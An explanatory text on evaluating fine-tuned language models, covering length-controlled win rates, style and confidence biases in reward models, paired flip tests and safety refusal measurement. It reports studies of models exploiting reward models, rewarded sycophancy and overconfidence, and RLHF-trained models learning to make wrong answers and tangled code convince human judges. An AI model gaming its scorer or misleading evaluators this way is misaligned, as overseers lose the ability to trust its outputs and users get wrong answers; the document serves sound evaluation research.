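Assuming a straight line is a strong assumption, since 100 extra tokens may matter more in a short answer than in a long one. If nearly every tuned answer is much longer than its counterpart, the estimate is also an extrapolation. A histogram of $\Delta L$ shows whether enough pairs are near zero. The reference answers needed for score normalization provide another check on $b$, because regressing their centered scores on their lengths shows how scores vary with length before training has changed anything else.

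### Length-controlled win rates

The same idea works for a judge's verdicts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{s}+\psi\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

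Here $\theta$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $\phi$ is the effect of length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because $\tanh$ levels off, very large length differences have little more effect than moderate ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. If we leave out the difficulty term and set $\theta=0.2$ and $\phi=0.55$, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a predicted win rate of 65% and a length-controlled win rate of 55%.

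To test the method, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is modest evidence because the increase was not quite statistically significant and Arena voters may favor long answers too. For an older GPT-4, the controlled rate still rose from 21.6% with the concise instruction to 33.8% with the detailed one, so either the correction was incomplete or the added detail improved the answers.

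A simpler method averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter, but it is easy to distort. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, this average rose by 40.8 points. The same change raised the regression's result from 3.7% to 12.2%, and would have raised it to 25.9% without a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small. Developers are unlikely to truncate answers on purpose, but a model that sometimes breaks off early could produce the same pattern.

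No method can correct for length if the model writes only long answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and gives the example of a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers to provide a comparison.

### Recent gains that survived adjustment

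Length explains less in two experiments from 2026. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on different mixes of math, general-knowledge and chat prompts, with either an automatic answer checker or a reward model. They then used style control to remove the estimated effects of length and Markdown formatting from win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts. This lowered the win rates of runs that included open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change the ranking of the runs. The run with chat prompts and a reward model fell from 79.4% to 77.0%, and the run with math prompts and a checker fell from 64.2% to 62.8%, so the gap between them narrowed only from 15.2 to 14.2 points.

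On AlpacaEval, the adjustment was larger:

| Training prompts and reward | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| Half math and half chat, reward model | 68.1% | 54.0% |
| Math, reward model | 33.2% | 34.3% |
| Math, checker | 30.8% | 29.9% |

The order is again the same, but two runs that look tied on the raw rate are 7 points apart after adjustment. The adjustment lowered the mixed run's rate more, even though its answers were shorter, with a median of 665 tokens against 729. This can happen because the regression fits a separate $\phi$ for each model. The correction for the chat run shrank from 13.3 points after ten epochs to 7.6 after fifteen. Because corrections vary this much, a controlled rate should be reported with an error range.

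The checker runs improved without producing longer answers. Their median answer had about 440 tokens, compared with 668 for the base model, while their controlled win rates were around 30% or higher, compared with 4.3% for the base model. Some of that gain may come from learning to finish answers within the token limit, since a quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard answers reached it.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four models without knowing which was which. One was the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were DPO-tuned versions of Llama, one trained on many people's pooled preferences and the other also trained on each participant's own earlier ratings.

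After the first reply, the odds of choosing the personalized model were 1.46 times those of choosing the original, and the odds of choosing the pooled model were 1.31 times those of choosing the original. The tuned models' first replies were longer, averaging 355 characters against the original's 306. Participants tended to pick longer replies: for every 100 characters of extra length, the odds rose by a factor of 1.57, so the 49-character difference corresponds to a factor of $1.57^{0.49}\approx1.25$. Dividing both ratios by this factor gives rough length-adjusted estimates of about 1.17 for the personalized model and 1.05 for the pooled one. The paper's regressions show a similar pattern. When they include length, the personalized model keeps a significant advantage, while the pooled model's advantage shrinks much more.

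Some of the preference for the tuned models that remained after controlling for length seems to have been a preference for flattery. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI grader rated the tuned models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.46 points higher for specificity. At equal length, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with participant ratings 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and each additional point of specificity with ratings 4.9 points higher. Multiplying the two figures for each trait gives about 1.1 rating points for sycophancy and 2.2 for specificity. These estimates are based on correlations, so they are only suggestive.

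### Rewriting answers to separate style from content

Regression relies on style differences that happen to occur. Rewriting creates them deliberately. The evaluator has another model shorten each tuned answer to the reference answer's length and remove its formatting, without dropping any claims. The same model then expands and formats each reference answer without adding claims. People check a sample to make sure the content hasn't changed, and the scorer rates all four versions. Here is an invented result:

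| Average score | Short and plain | Long and formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's content | 1.0 (original) | 1.8 (rewritten) |
| Tuned model's content | 1.5 (rewritten) | 2.4 (original) |

The original answers differ by 1.4. When style is held equal, the tuned model's content accounts for 0.5 or 0.6 of that difference, so most of the gain comes from style. The rewriting model has its own style, so it should also paraphrase the originals at their existing length.

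The opposite test keeps the style and changes the content. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,203 pairs of answers in which the worse answer has much the same length, structure and tone as the better one but contains a flaw, such as a missing step in a legal argument. Eight reward models scored the better answer higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs. If a reward model does badly on such pairs, a higher score from it is weak evidence of better content.

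Developers can run a similar check before training. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs in which the better answer is concise and the worse one is wordy. Models trained with reward models that were more accurate on these pairs tended to do better on AlpacaEval with length control than without it.

### Confident wording

Style also includes confident wording, such as "I am certain", a missing "probably", or a stated confidence of 9 out of 10. This wording is distinct from token probability, since a model can write "certainly" before an answer that it gives in only 40% of samples. If training removes hedges from the model's answers, its most likely words change, so a token-level test can register a change in behavior even when the recommendation is the same.

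In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They made two copies of each answer they took from RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, and ended one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the benchmark had labeled the answer good or bad. DPO-trained models used as implicit reward models showed the same bias. The copies differed only in their confidence scores, so length and style can't explain the preference.

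The effect on trained models is less clear. On a set of common-sense questions, models stated high confidence more often after PPO or DPO than before. Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error (calculated from stated confidence) fell in nine of twelve tests. Accuracy rose in all nine, which can reduce the error even if the model's stated confidence stays the same.

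A second PPO run tested the bias better by asking for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the score could affect the reward. Calibration error was higher than with ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve tests. On the common-sense questions with step-by-step reasoning, it was 0.265, compared with 0.177 for ordinary PPO.

One of the paper's remedies scores the answer without its confidence statement and then adjusts the reward:

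$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. With $\bar r=0$, an answer that scores 1 receives 1.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores −1 receives −1.8 and −0.2 respectively, so high confidence now lowers the score when the answer is poor. On the common-sense questions with direct answers, this reduced calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

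Evidence on ordinary hedging is more mixed. The *HARVE* benchmark includes pairs of answers on law, policy and compliance, one with appropriate caveats and one with those caveats removed. The eight reward models scored the version with caveats higher in 21% to 77% of pairs, and only two scored the stripped version higher more often than not. Reward models therefore differ enough that each one needs its own test.

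Adding a hedge count to the regression can help, but no list of style features is complete. For example, a hedge count would miss the behavior described in *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where creative-writing models append long explanations of how well the answer meets the request, even when it doesn't.

### Style and exploitation inside the reward model

Subtracting a style term from the score assumes that the scorer's response to style is separate from its other errors. Liu and colleagues found that the two overlap. The reward models they studied score an answer by taking the inner product of a fixed weight vector and a hidden vector that summarizes the prompt and answer. They averaged the differences between the two answers' hidden vectors over pairs in which the flawed answer had scored higher, which gave them an *exploitation direction*. They also derived a *style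 direction* by comparing the longest and shortest quarters of a set of good answers.

The exploitation and style directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The style direction represented more than token count, since its correlation with length differences was only 0.20. The researchers then removed parts of the exploitation direction from the weight vector and measured how often the reward models scored the sound answer higher. On the flaws that each model handled worst, this rate averaged 62% before any removal. Removing the style direction alone lowered it by 0.8 points, removing the part of the exploitation direction unrelated to style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole exploitation direction raised it by 16.7 points.

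Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that style and exploitation interact inside the model. There may be a simpler explanation, because accuracy changes only when the ranking of two answers flips. If a flawed answer scores 1.0 higher than a better one and each correction reduces that lead by 0.6, neither correction alone changes the ranking, but both together do. Under either explanation, correcting for style alone did little to make these reward models harder to exploit. A gain that remains after controlling for style may therefore still come from exploiting the scorer.

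### When extra length is real content

All these adjustments can also remove real improvement. Suppose training teaches a model to add a correct 40-token warning to answers about medication. The answers with the warning are longer and better, so the regression attributes the improvement to length. The adjusted gain falls toward zero, although users are better off.

DatologyAI found something similar in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared models on tasks with checkable answers while holding output length fixed. Generic wordiness did not improve accuracy. Longer outputs with step-by-step reasoning did better than concise ones in four of eight skill groups for models with 2 billion parameters, and in one of eight for models with 4 billion. Two models could not be compared at equal length because one averaged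 1,284 tokens and the other about 30, and their output lengths overlapped by only 2.2%.

An evaluator should therefore publish both the raw and the adjusted figure. The raw figure shows whether judges prefer the answers as users would receive them, and the adjusted figure estimates whether they would still prefer them at equal length and style. If the raw figure rises and the adjusted one doesn't, the extra text could be padding or useful content. To find out which, the evaluator can list the facts or steps a good answer to each prompt needs before looking at any answers, then count how many each model includes. The evaluator should also count errors, since a longer answer has more room for those too. If the share of medication answers with a correct warning rises from 20% to 90% and errors don't increase, the improvement is real even if the adjusted figure hasn't changed.

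## Testing decisions on generated answers

Counting facts and errors works when training aims to change the content of answers. Many training runs instead aim to change a decision, such as whether an assistant asks a question or guesses. Suppose a company fine-tunes its support assistant to ask what the customer means when a request is ambiguous. In a decision-level evaluation, the company gives new requests to both the reference model and the tuned model, records whether each answer asks for clarification, and counts the requests on which the two models differ.

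### Planning the test before training

The evaluator starts by describing the intended change precisely enough that two people reading the same answer would agree on whether it shows the change. "More helpful" is too vague for this, so the description might instead be "When a request has two plausible meanings, the model asks which one the customer intends." The evaluator should also choose the number of prompts, the smallest gain worth having and the statistical test before seeing the results, because someone who chooses them afterward can usually find a combination that looks good. For the same reason, prompts that helped to pick the best checkpoint can't also serve as the final test.

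The test prompts must be new, not paraphrases of training prompts, and they must leave room for change. If the reference model already responds to 98% of ambiguous requests with a clarifying question, a test on 500 such requests can show only ten improvements. A pilot run of the reference model can show which prompts leave room, but its answers should not be reused in the final comparison. Suppose the model responds with a clarifying question half the time on every request, and the evaluator keeps only the requests where it didn't. If those pilot answers are the baseline, a second run of the same model will appear to improve on about half of the requests.

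Another set of prompts covers cases where the decision should stay the same. Here, these are clear requests that the assistant should carry out without asking. Without these prompts, a model that has learned when to ask looks the same as one that has learned to always ask.

Both models then answer with the same system prompt, temperature, sampling limits and maximum length, ideally those of the deployed product, because a result applies to the settings that produced it. Evaluation settings often differ from training settings. For example, *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sampled at temperature 1.0 from the 200 most probable tokens during training, but at temperature 0.7 from the top 50 during evaluation.

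Finally, coders assign each answer one code from a short list, such as "asks", "guesses" and "unusable". They should see the answers in random order, without the model's name or the expected decision. Showing the expected decision can bias the codes. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges labeled which fairness principle a model had applied in each of 4,478 answers, and the judges' prompt included the principle that the scenario satisfied. The judges agreed on 77.5% of answers. In some of the disagreements, the second judge had named the principle from its prompt instead of the one in the model's reasoning.

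Coding errors create false flips. If a coder gets 5% of answers wrong at random, two answers with the same decision receive different codes 9.5% of the time. Across 500 prompts where the decision stayed the same, that produces about 48 false flips.

### The flip table and McNemar's test

Suppose the support assistant's results on 500 ambiguous requests look like this:

| | Tuned model asks | Tuned model doesn't ask |
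|---|---|---|
| **Reference model asks** | 278 | 22 |
| **Reference model doesn't ask** | 40 | 160 |

The reference model asks on 300 requests and the tuned model on 318, a net gain of 3.6 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, ignores the 438 requests on which the models agree. If training had no overall effect, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 22 is then

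$$p=2\sum_{k=40}^{62}\binom{62}{k}\frac{1}{2^{62}}\approx 0.03.$$

A common approximation uses the statistic $(|40-22|-1)^2/62=4.66$ and gives nearly the same result. The 1 in the numerator corrects for approximating whole counts with a smooth curve. Without it, $p$ would be 0.02.

The pairing makes a large difference here. An unpaired test of the two rates, 60.0% and 63.6%, would give a $p$ of about 0.24, because it would count the variation in difficulty between prompts as noise. Still, the evidence is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 6.7 points, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size would require about 750 prompts.

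The same net gain can come from very different runs:

| Flips toward asking | Flips away | Net gain | Requests with a changed decision | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 3.6 points | 3.6% | below 0.0001 |
| 40 | 22 | 3.6 points | 12.4% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 82 | 3.6 points | 36.4% | 0.21 |

The average improvement would be the same for all three runs. In the first, training changed decisions in only one direction. In the last, decisions changed on more than a third of requests, and the net gain could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test only tests whether flips favor one direction, so 31 flips each way would give a $p$ of 1, although customers might notice the difference on those 62 requests.

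The individual flips are also worth reading. If 15 of the 22 losses involve refunds, the developer has found a specific problem that the 3.6-point figure alone would not show.

The clear requests go in a separate table. Suppose there are 200 of them, and the tuned model starts asking needless questions on 30 and stops on 4. Needless questions then rise from 10 to 36, or from 5% to 18%. This 13-point rise is much larger than the 3.6-point gain on ambiguous requests, so the model has mostly learned to ask more often, and it distinguishes ambiguous from clear requests less well than before.

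McNemar's test assumes that prompts are independent, so twenty sampled answers to one prompt don't count as twenty prompts, and neither do twenty rewordings of it. With several answers per prompt, the evaluator can calculate how often each model asks on each prompt and apply a paired test to the differences.

### Flips that come from noise

When models sample their answers, some decisions differ between any two runs, even with the same weights. Running each model twice shows how many. The second run should use fresh samples and fresh coding, so that the count also includes differences caused by coding errors.

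To use these repeat runs properly, let $p$ be the reference model's probability of asking on a given request and $q$ the tuned model's. Two runs of the reference model disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the tuned model with probability $2q(1-q)$. A run of each disagrees with probability

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2}+(p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the noise, measured as the average of the two models' own disagreement rates. The second is the squared change in the model's behavior. If the reference model's two runs differ on 44 of the 500 requests and the tuned model's differ on 32, noise accounts for about 38 of the 62 flips. The remaining 24 flips are 4.8% of the requests, so the probability typically changed by $\sqrt{0.048}$, or about 22 percentage points. With counts this small, the estimate of 24 has a standard error of roughly 8.

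Both models need a repeat run because fine-tuning often makes a model more consistent. In the earlier example, where the probability of a safe action rises from 0.6 to 0.9, two runs of the reference model disagree 48% of the time, while the reference and tuned models disagree only 42% of the time. Someone who repeated only the reference model would conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing. Two runs of the tuned model disagree 18% of the time, so the noise is the average of 48% and 18%, or 33%. The excess is 9 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.3 rise in probability.

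Noise in individual answers doesn't bias the net gain, since it pushes flips in both directions. It does make the gain harder to detect.

Some noise remains at temperature zero. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order depending on how many prompts they process at once, and the rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is most probable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this on Qwen2.5-0.5B by running the same text alone and then in a batch of 32. The most probable token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions at bfloat16 precision, 45 at float16, and none at full 32-bit precision.

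One changed token early in an answer can alter everything after it. On grade-school math problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Most such differences don't change the decision, but some will change it.

When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated a run with the same batch size, they found no differences. An identical rerun at temperature zero can therefore make results look more reproducible than they are, so the evaluator should change the batch size between runs. Even then, some differences may be missed, because in one of their tests batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens but affected more than half of the positions in texts of 256.

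The same paper fine-tuned models with a penalty for narrow gaps between the two most probable tokens. This cut the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Because the penalty does not depend on which token is correct, the result shows directly that greater confidence alone can make a model's answers more repeatable.

### Why a good fit to pairs doesn't guarantee better answers

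When no single decision matters most, developers usually fall back on win rate. Unlike accuracy on fixed pairs, it is at least based on text that the model generates. In the 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, win rate and accuracy eventually moved in opposite directions.

A theoretical argument for preferring win rate comes from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*. They set two conditions for any score that claims to measure a model by people's preferences. First, with one prompt, one answer and one competing answer, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. Second, prompts and answers must count in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that only one family of scores meets both conditions:

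$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the competing model and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy violates the second condition. Suppose a service sends half its traffic to each of two models. On some pair, the first model gives the chosen response a probability of 30% and the rejected one 10%, while the second gives them 10% and 20%. The service then produces them with probabilities of 20% and 15%. Its ranking accuracy on the pair is 100%, the same as the first model's, even though half of its answers come from a model that scores 0%. Its win rate is the average of the two models' win rates, as the condition requires.

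The proof is sound, but the word "only" holds just under its conditions. The second condition requires plain averaging, which excludes worst-case measures that matter for safety. The result also doesn't specify $h$ or the competing model, and different choices can rank two models differently. Most importantly, it concerns evaluation from preferences alone. If the developer has a goal that doesn't depend on which answer people like, such as correctness or asking before guessing, the proof is no reason to prefer win rate to a measure of that goal.

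Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among DPO checkpoints by win rate, and the experiments in *Ultra-DPO* support this. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and, separately, with GRPO against a learned reward model. They used GPT-5.2 to compare 1,000 generated answers from each tuned model with those of the SFT reference model, and calculated reward accuracy on 1,000 held-out human-labeled pairs.

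As the DPO models moved further from the reference model, their held-out accuracy, which measures how well they ranked other people's texts, kept rising, but the win rate of their own answers peaked and then fell. Overfitting to the training pairs can't explain this, because accuracy was measured on held-out pairs. In the GRPO runs, reward and win rate rose together throughout the range tested, which fits the idea that training on the model's own answers keeps the two linked. These runs don't show that the link would survive longer training, and the over-optimization results for reward models give reason to doubt it.

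The decline under DPO can be very small. In the run that He and colleagues used to compare training costs, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. With 1,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a 0.3-point drop alone would not justify choosing the earlier checkpoint.

The two measures also diverged in the other direction when the researchers varied the amount of preference data. Held-out pair accuracy leveled off at about half of the dataset, while the win rate kept improving well beyond that. A developer who watched only pair accuracy would have stopped collecting data too early.

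Part of the reason may be that a model's implicit reward ranks the model's own answers poorly. He and colleagues trained a model with their own method, which extends DPO with a reward for the model's newly generated answers. During training, they sampled two answers to each of 1,000 new prompts and checked which one the implicit reward scored higher. It agreed with GPT-5.2 on 60.3% of pairs early in training and 54.6% at the end, when guessing would give 50%.

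This casts doubt on another of the paper's conclusions. At large distances from the reference model, the models trained with a separate reward model fell below 50% accuracy on the human-labeled pairs, which the paper takes as a sign that part of their reward gain came from exploiting the reward model. That may be true, but the DPO runs showed that accuracy on fixed pairs is an unreliable guide to generated answers, and this applies whether accuracy falls or rises.

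Two judges of generated answers can disagree as well. DPO's average win rate over three runs was 84.3% and GRPO's was 81.6%, but a Skywork reward model scored GRPO's answers higher, 8.2 to 6.6. A win rate also doesn't show why the judge preferred an answer. The support assistant could win 84% of comparisons through better formatting without changing any of its decisions.

### Training a model to talk like a pirate

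An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong shows that preference training can leave the intended behavior out of new answers altogether. It appears in the comments on SebastianP's post *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities* (2026), which is about models that get worse at hard math after SFT on another model's answers. A reader asked whether DPO would avoid the damage, and SebastianP replied that it did but could teach less.

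An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated both responses in every pair, the chosen one in pirate speech and the rejected one in ordinary English. After DPO on these pairs, Qwen3-30B did not talk like a pirate. SebastianP tried longer training, a higher learning rate and a variant of DPO, but lowering $\beta$ worked best. The model then used pirate speech some of the time, but it also broke down on ordinary chat and math prompts, sometimes producing only a repeated string of brackets and asterisks.

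The comments don't report the loss or the accuracy on the pairs, so it is unclear whether the model had fitted them. It could easily have done so without changing what it generates. Suppose the reference model gives a pirate response a log-probability of −300 and the ordinary one −100, and training at $\beta=0.1$ moves them to −285 and −105. The margin is now 2, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, and the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the ordinary response is still $e^{180}$ times more likely, so the model will almost never generate the pirate one.

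At $\beta=0.01$, a margin of 2 requires the log-ratio to rise by 200, which makes the two responses equally likely. This would explain why lowering $\beta$ helped. It would also explain the damage, because such a large change moves the model much further from its starting point.

Oliver Daniels, a PhD student, repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model and again got no general pirate speech. In a second version, the prompts also asked the model to play a fictional character, in both training and testing. In this version, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, answered like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. Daniels infers that DPO can instill a behavior only if the model represents the difference between the preferred and rejected responses as that behavior, and if the behavior is already close enough to what the model would do that a wider margin can bring it out.

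The second condition fits the arithmetic above, but the 60% is weak evidence for either condition because the model and the prompt changed at the same time. Daniels doesn't report how often the untuned model talks like a pirate when asked to play a character. Running the reference model on the same prompts would show how much of the 60% came from training.

### When decisions change in the wrong way

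A large and statistically significant change in decisions can still miss the goal. Han and colleagues wanted models to judge fairness as people do. Their data came from 150 people who each imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Participants answered some questions about whether their share was acceptable and others about whether they would rather swap with another pirate. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-4-14B on 1,190 of these answers and tested it on 310 others from scenarios not used in training.

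Its agreement with people rose from 46.0% to 72.8%, averaged over five versions of the question. Most of the gain came from two versions that showed every pirate's share and asked whether the model's own was acceptable:

| What the model knew about values | Before | After | Most common human answer to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own | 27.4% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| Its own and the other pirates' | 5.7% | 64.2% | 79.2% |

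The last column is the agreement a model would reach by always giving the answer most people gave to that question. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 mostly answered "No" to these questions. Afterwards, it answered "Yes" to every one, whether the share was generous or tiny. The 79.5% and 64.2% are therefore the proportions of people who said yes. Gemma-3-27B reached the same two figures after fine-tuning, so it had probably learned the same rule.

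Splitting the test cases by the human answer would have exposed the problem. The tuned model agrees with people on all the cases where they said yes and none of the cases where they said no, so its average agreement across the two groups is 50%. In the support example, clear requests expose the same problem, because a model that always asks is wrong on them.

The 5.7% also looks oddly low. If 64.2% of people said yes, a model that always said no would have scored 35.8%. It seems more likely that some of Phi-4's answers were unusable and counted as wrong than that it disagreed with people on almost every question, in both directions. If unusable answers were counted as wrong, part of the gain came from learning the answer format. Coding those answers separately would show how much.

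### When people approve of wrong answers

In the treasure example, human answers were the target, but when a question has a right answer, human judgment can be unreliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes models more correct or only more convincing.

The researchers used two tasks in which they could check correctness independently. In the first, a Llama 2 7B model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a DeepSeek 7B model wrote short programs. Both models went through SFT and then PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because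 a pilot study showed that people tend to check programs with two or three simple tests.

People then judged the answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written them. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. The ten programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned them more money.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
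|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, and on those people accepted the tuned model's answers far more often than the original's.

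The programming result would look excellent in a flip table based on human verdicts. A rise of 14.3 points on 250 programs is a net gain of roughly 36, which would pass McNemar's test at the 5% level even if every verdict had flipped. But the tuned model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the original's, which made errors harder to find, and some incorrect ones passed every test the programmers wrote. The programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they weren't being careless.

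The models were small by current standards, and the judges had only three minutes for 5,000 tokens. Their error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice was worse than guessing. The size of the effect may not carry over to other models or to judges with more time. Wen and colleagues did rule out the possibility that their PPO training didn't work. When they rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people much less often.

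The danger is greatest when the coders check answers the same way the training reward did. The programmers' few simple tests closely resembled the two used for the reward, while the full set averaged 34 per problem. For the reading questions, the reliable labels came from three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. Running more thorough checks like these on even 50 of the 500 prompts will show whether the coders' labels can be trusted on the tuned model's answers.

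## Checking whether safety fine-tuning changed what the model does

Safety fine-tuning is meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. A falling loss doesn't show that this worked, since refusals fell along with the loss in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. Evaluators therefore measure behavior, but they do so in four different ways and often report a change in one measurement as if it were a change in another.

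| Measurement | How to get it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening with a refusal | Add up the probabilities of openings such as "I can't" and "Sorry" | Small shifts toward or away from refusing | Everything after the first words |
| Refusal rate | Classify whole answers to harmful requests | How often the model declines | Whether the other answers do any harm |
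| Harmfulness rate | Have a judge rate the same answers | How often users get harmful help | Whether the safe answers are of any use |
| Over-refusal rate | Count refusals of harmless requests | What the extra caution costs | How the model handles harmful requests |

The opening probability takes the least compute of the four because it requires no sampled answers. It can reveal a shift too small to change the model's output at temperature zero, for example when the probability of a refusal opening rises from 10% to 40% but the model still complies. It is a poor guide to the rest of the answer, because a model can write "I can't recommend this" and then give the instructions anyway, or decline without using any stock phrase. A change confined to the first words may also not last, so it is weak evidence that training has changed the model's general behavior.

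### Safe answers that aren't refusals

An answer can be safe without refusing, or refuse and still do harm, so the refusal rate doesn't determine the harmfulness rate. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared the two on 91,090 answers to harmful requests, using a list of explicit refusal phrases to detect refusals and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to detect harm. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. The other 770 or so contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe, which is the correct rating when an answer declines and then helps.

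Sometimes a developer wants a model to give a safe answer instead of refusing. In *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), models rewrote a sensitive request to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then revised their original answer with that need in mind. On one benchmark, a judge model rated Qwen3.5 27B's revised answers more helpful than the originals in 70% of comparisons and less helpful in 4%. It rated the two equally harmless in nearly every case. The harmfulness rate would not show this improvement, and a lower refusal rate could make it look like a loss of safety.

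The harmlessness result depends on a judge that almost always declared a tie. In a check on 50 comparisons, people agreed with its harmlessness verdicts 81.6% of the time. If those comparisons were typical, most disagreements were over pairs where people saw a difference and the judge declared a tie.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions during training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five ordinary datasets. They tested a checkpoint from each of five epochs on 1,840 harmful requests, and Llama Guard rated how harmful the answers were. For models trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, a second judge, from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, decided whether each answer complied with the request.

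Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, and the two rates were more closely correlated in larger models. In Llama 3.2 1B they often diverged. Harmfulness, measured by Llama Guard, fell between the first and last epoch, while compliance, measured by the SORRY-Bench judge, rose overall. A developer using only one judge would conclude that further training had made this model safer or less safe depending on which judge they used.

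Both judges could be right if the model complied more often but in harmless ways. The researchers suspect instead that small models' less coherent answers affect the judges. Reading a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree would help decide between these explanations.

The choice of test requests can also reverse the conclusion. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on grade-school math, its harmfulness rate was well below the original on SORRY-Bench requests but above it on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. The result also depends on when the model is tested, because harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and fell later.

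### When the answers stop making sense

One of the five datasets, the multiple-choice science test ARC, trained the models to answer with a single letter. Some of these models then gave single-letter answers to harmful requests too. A letter can't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard rated many of these answers unsafe.

At the checkpoints with the best ARC accuracy, the measured harmfulness rate had risen from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such scores to lost capability rather than lost safety.

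The same error can make a repair look better than it is. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the fine-tuned weights to preserve safety, lowered Qwen3 4B's rate on this task from 48.7% to between 4.5% and 5.8%. But it also made the answers more coherent, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from safer behavior.

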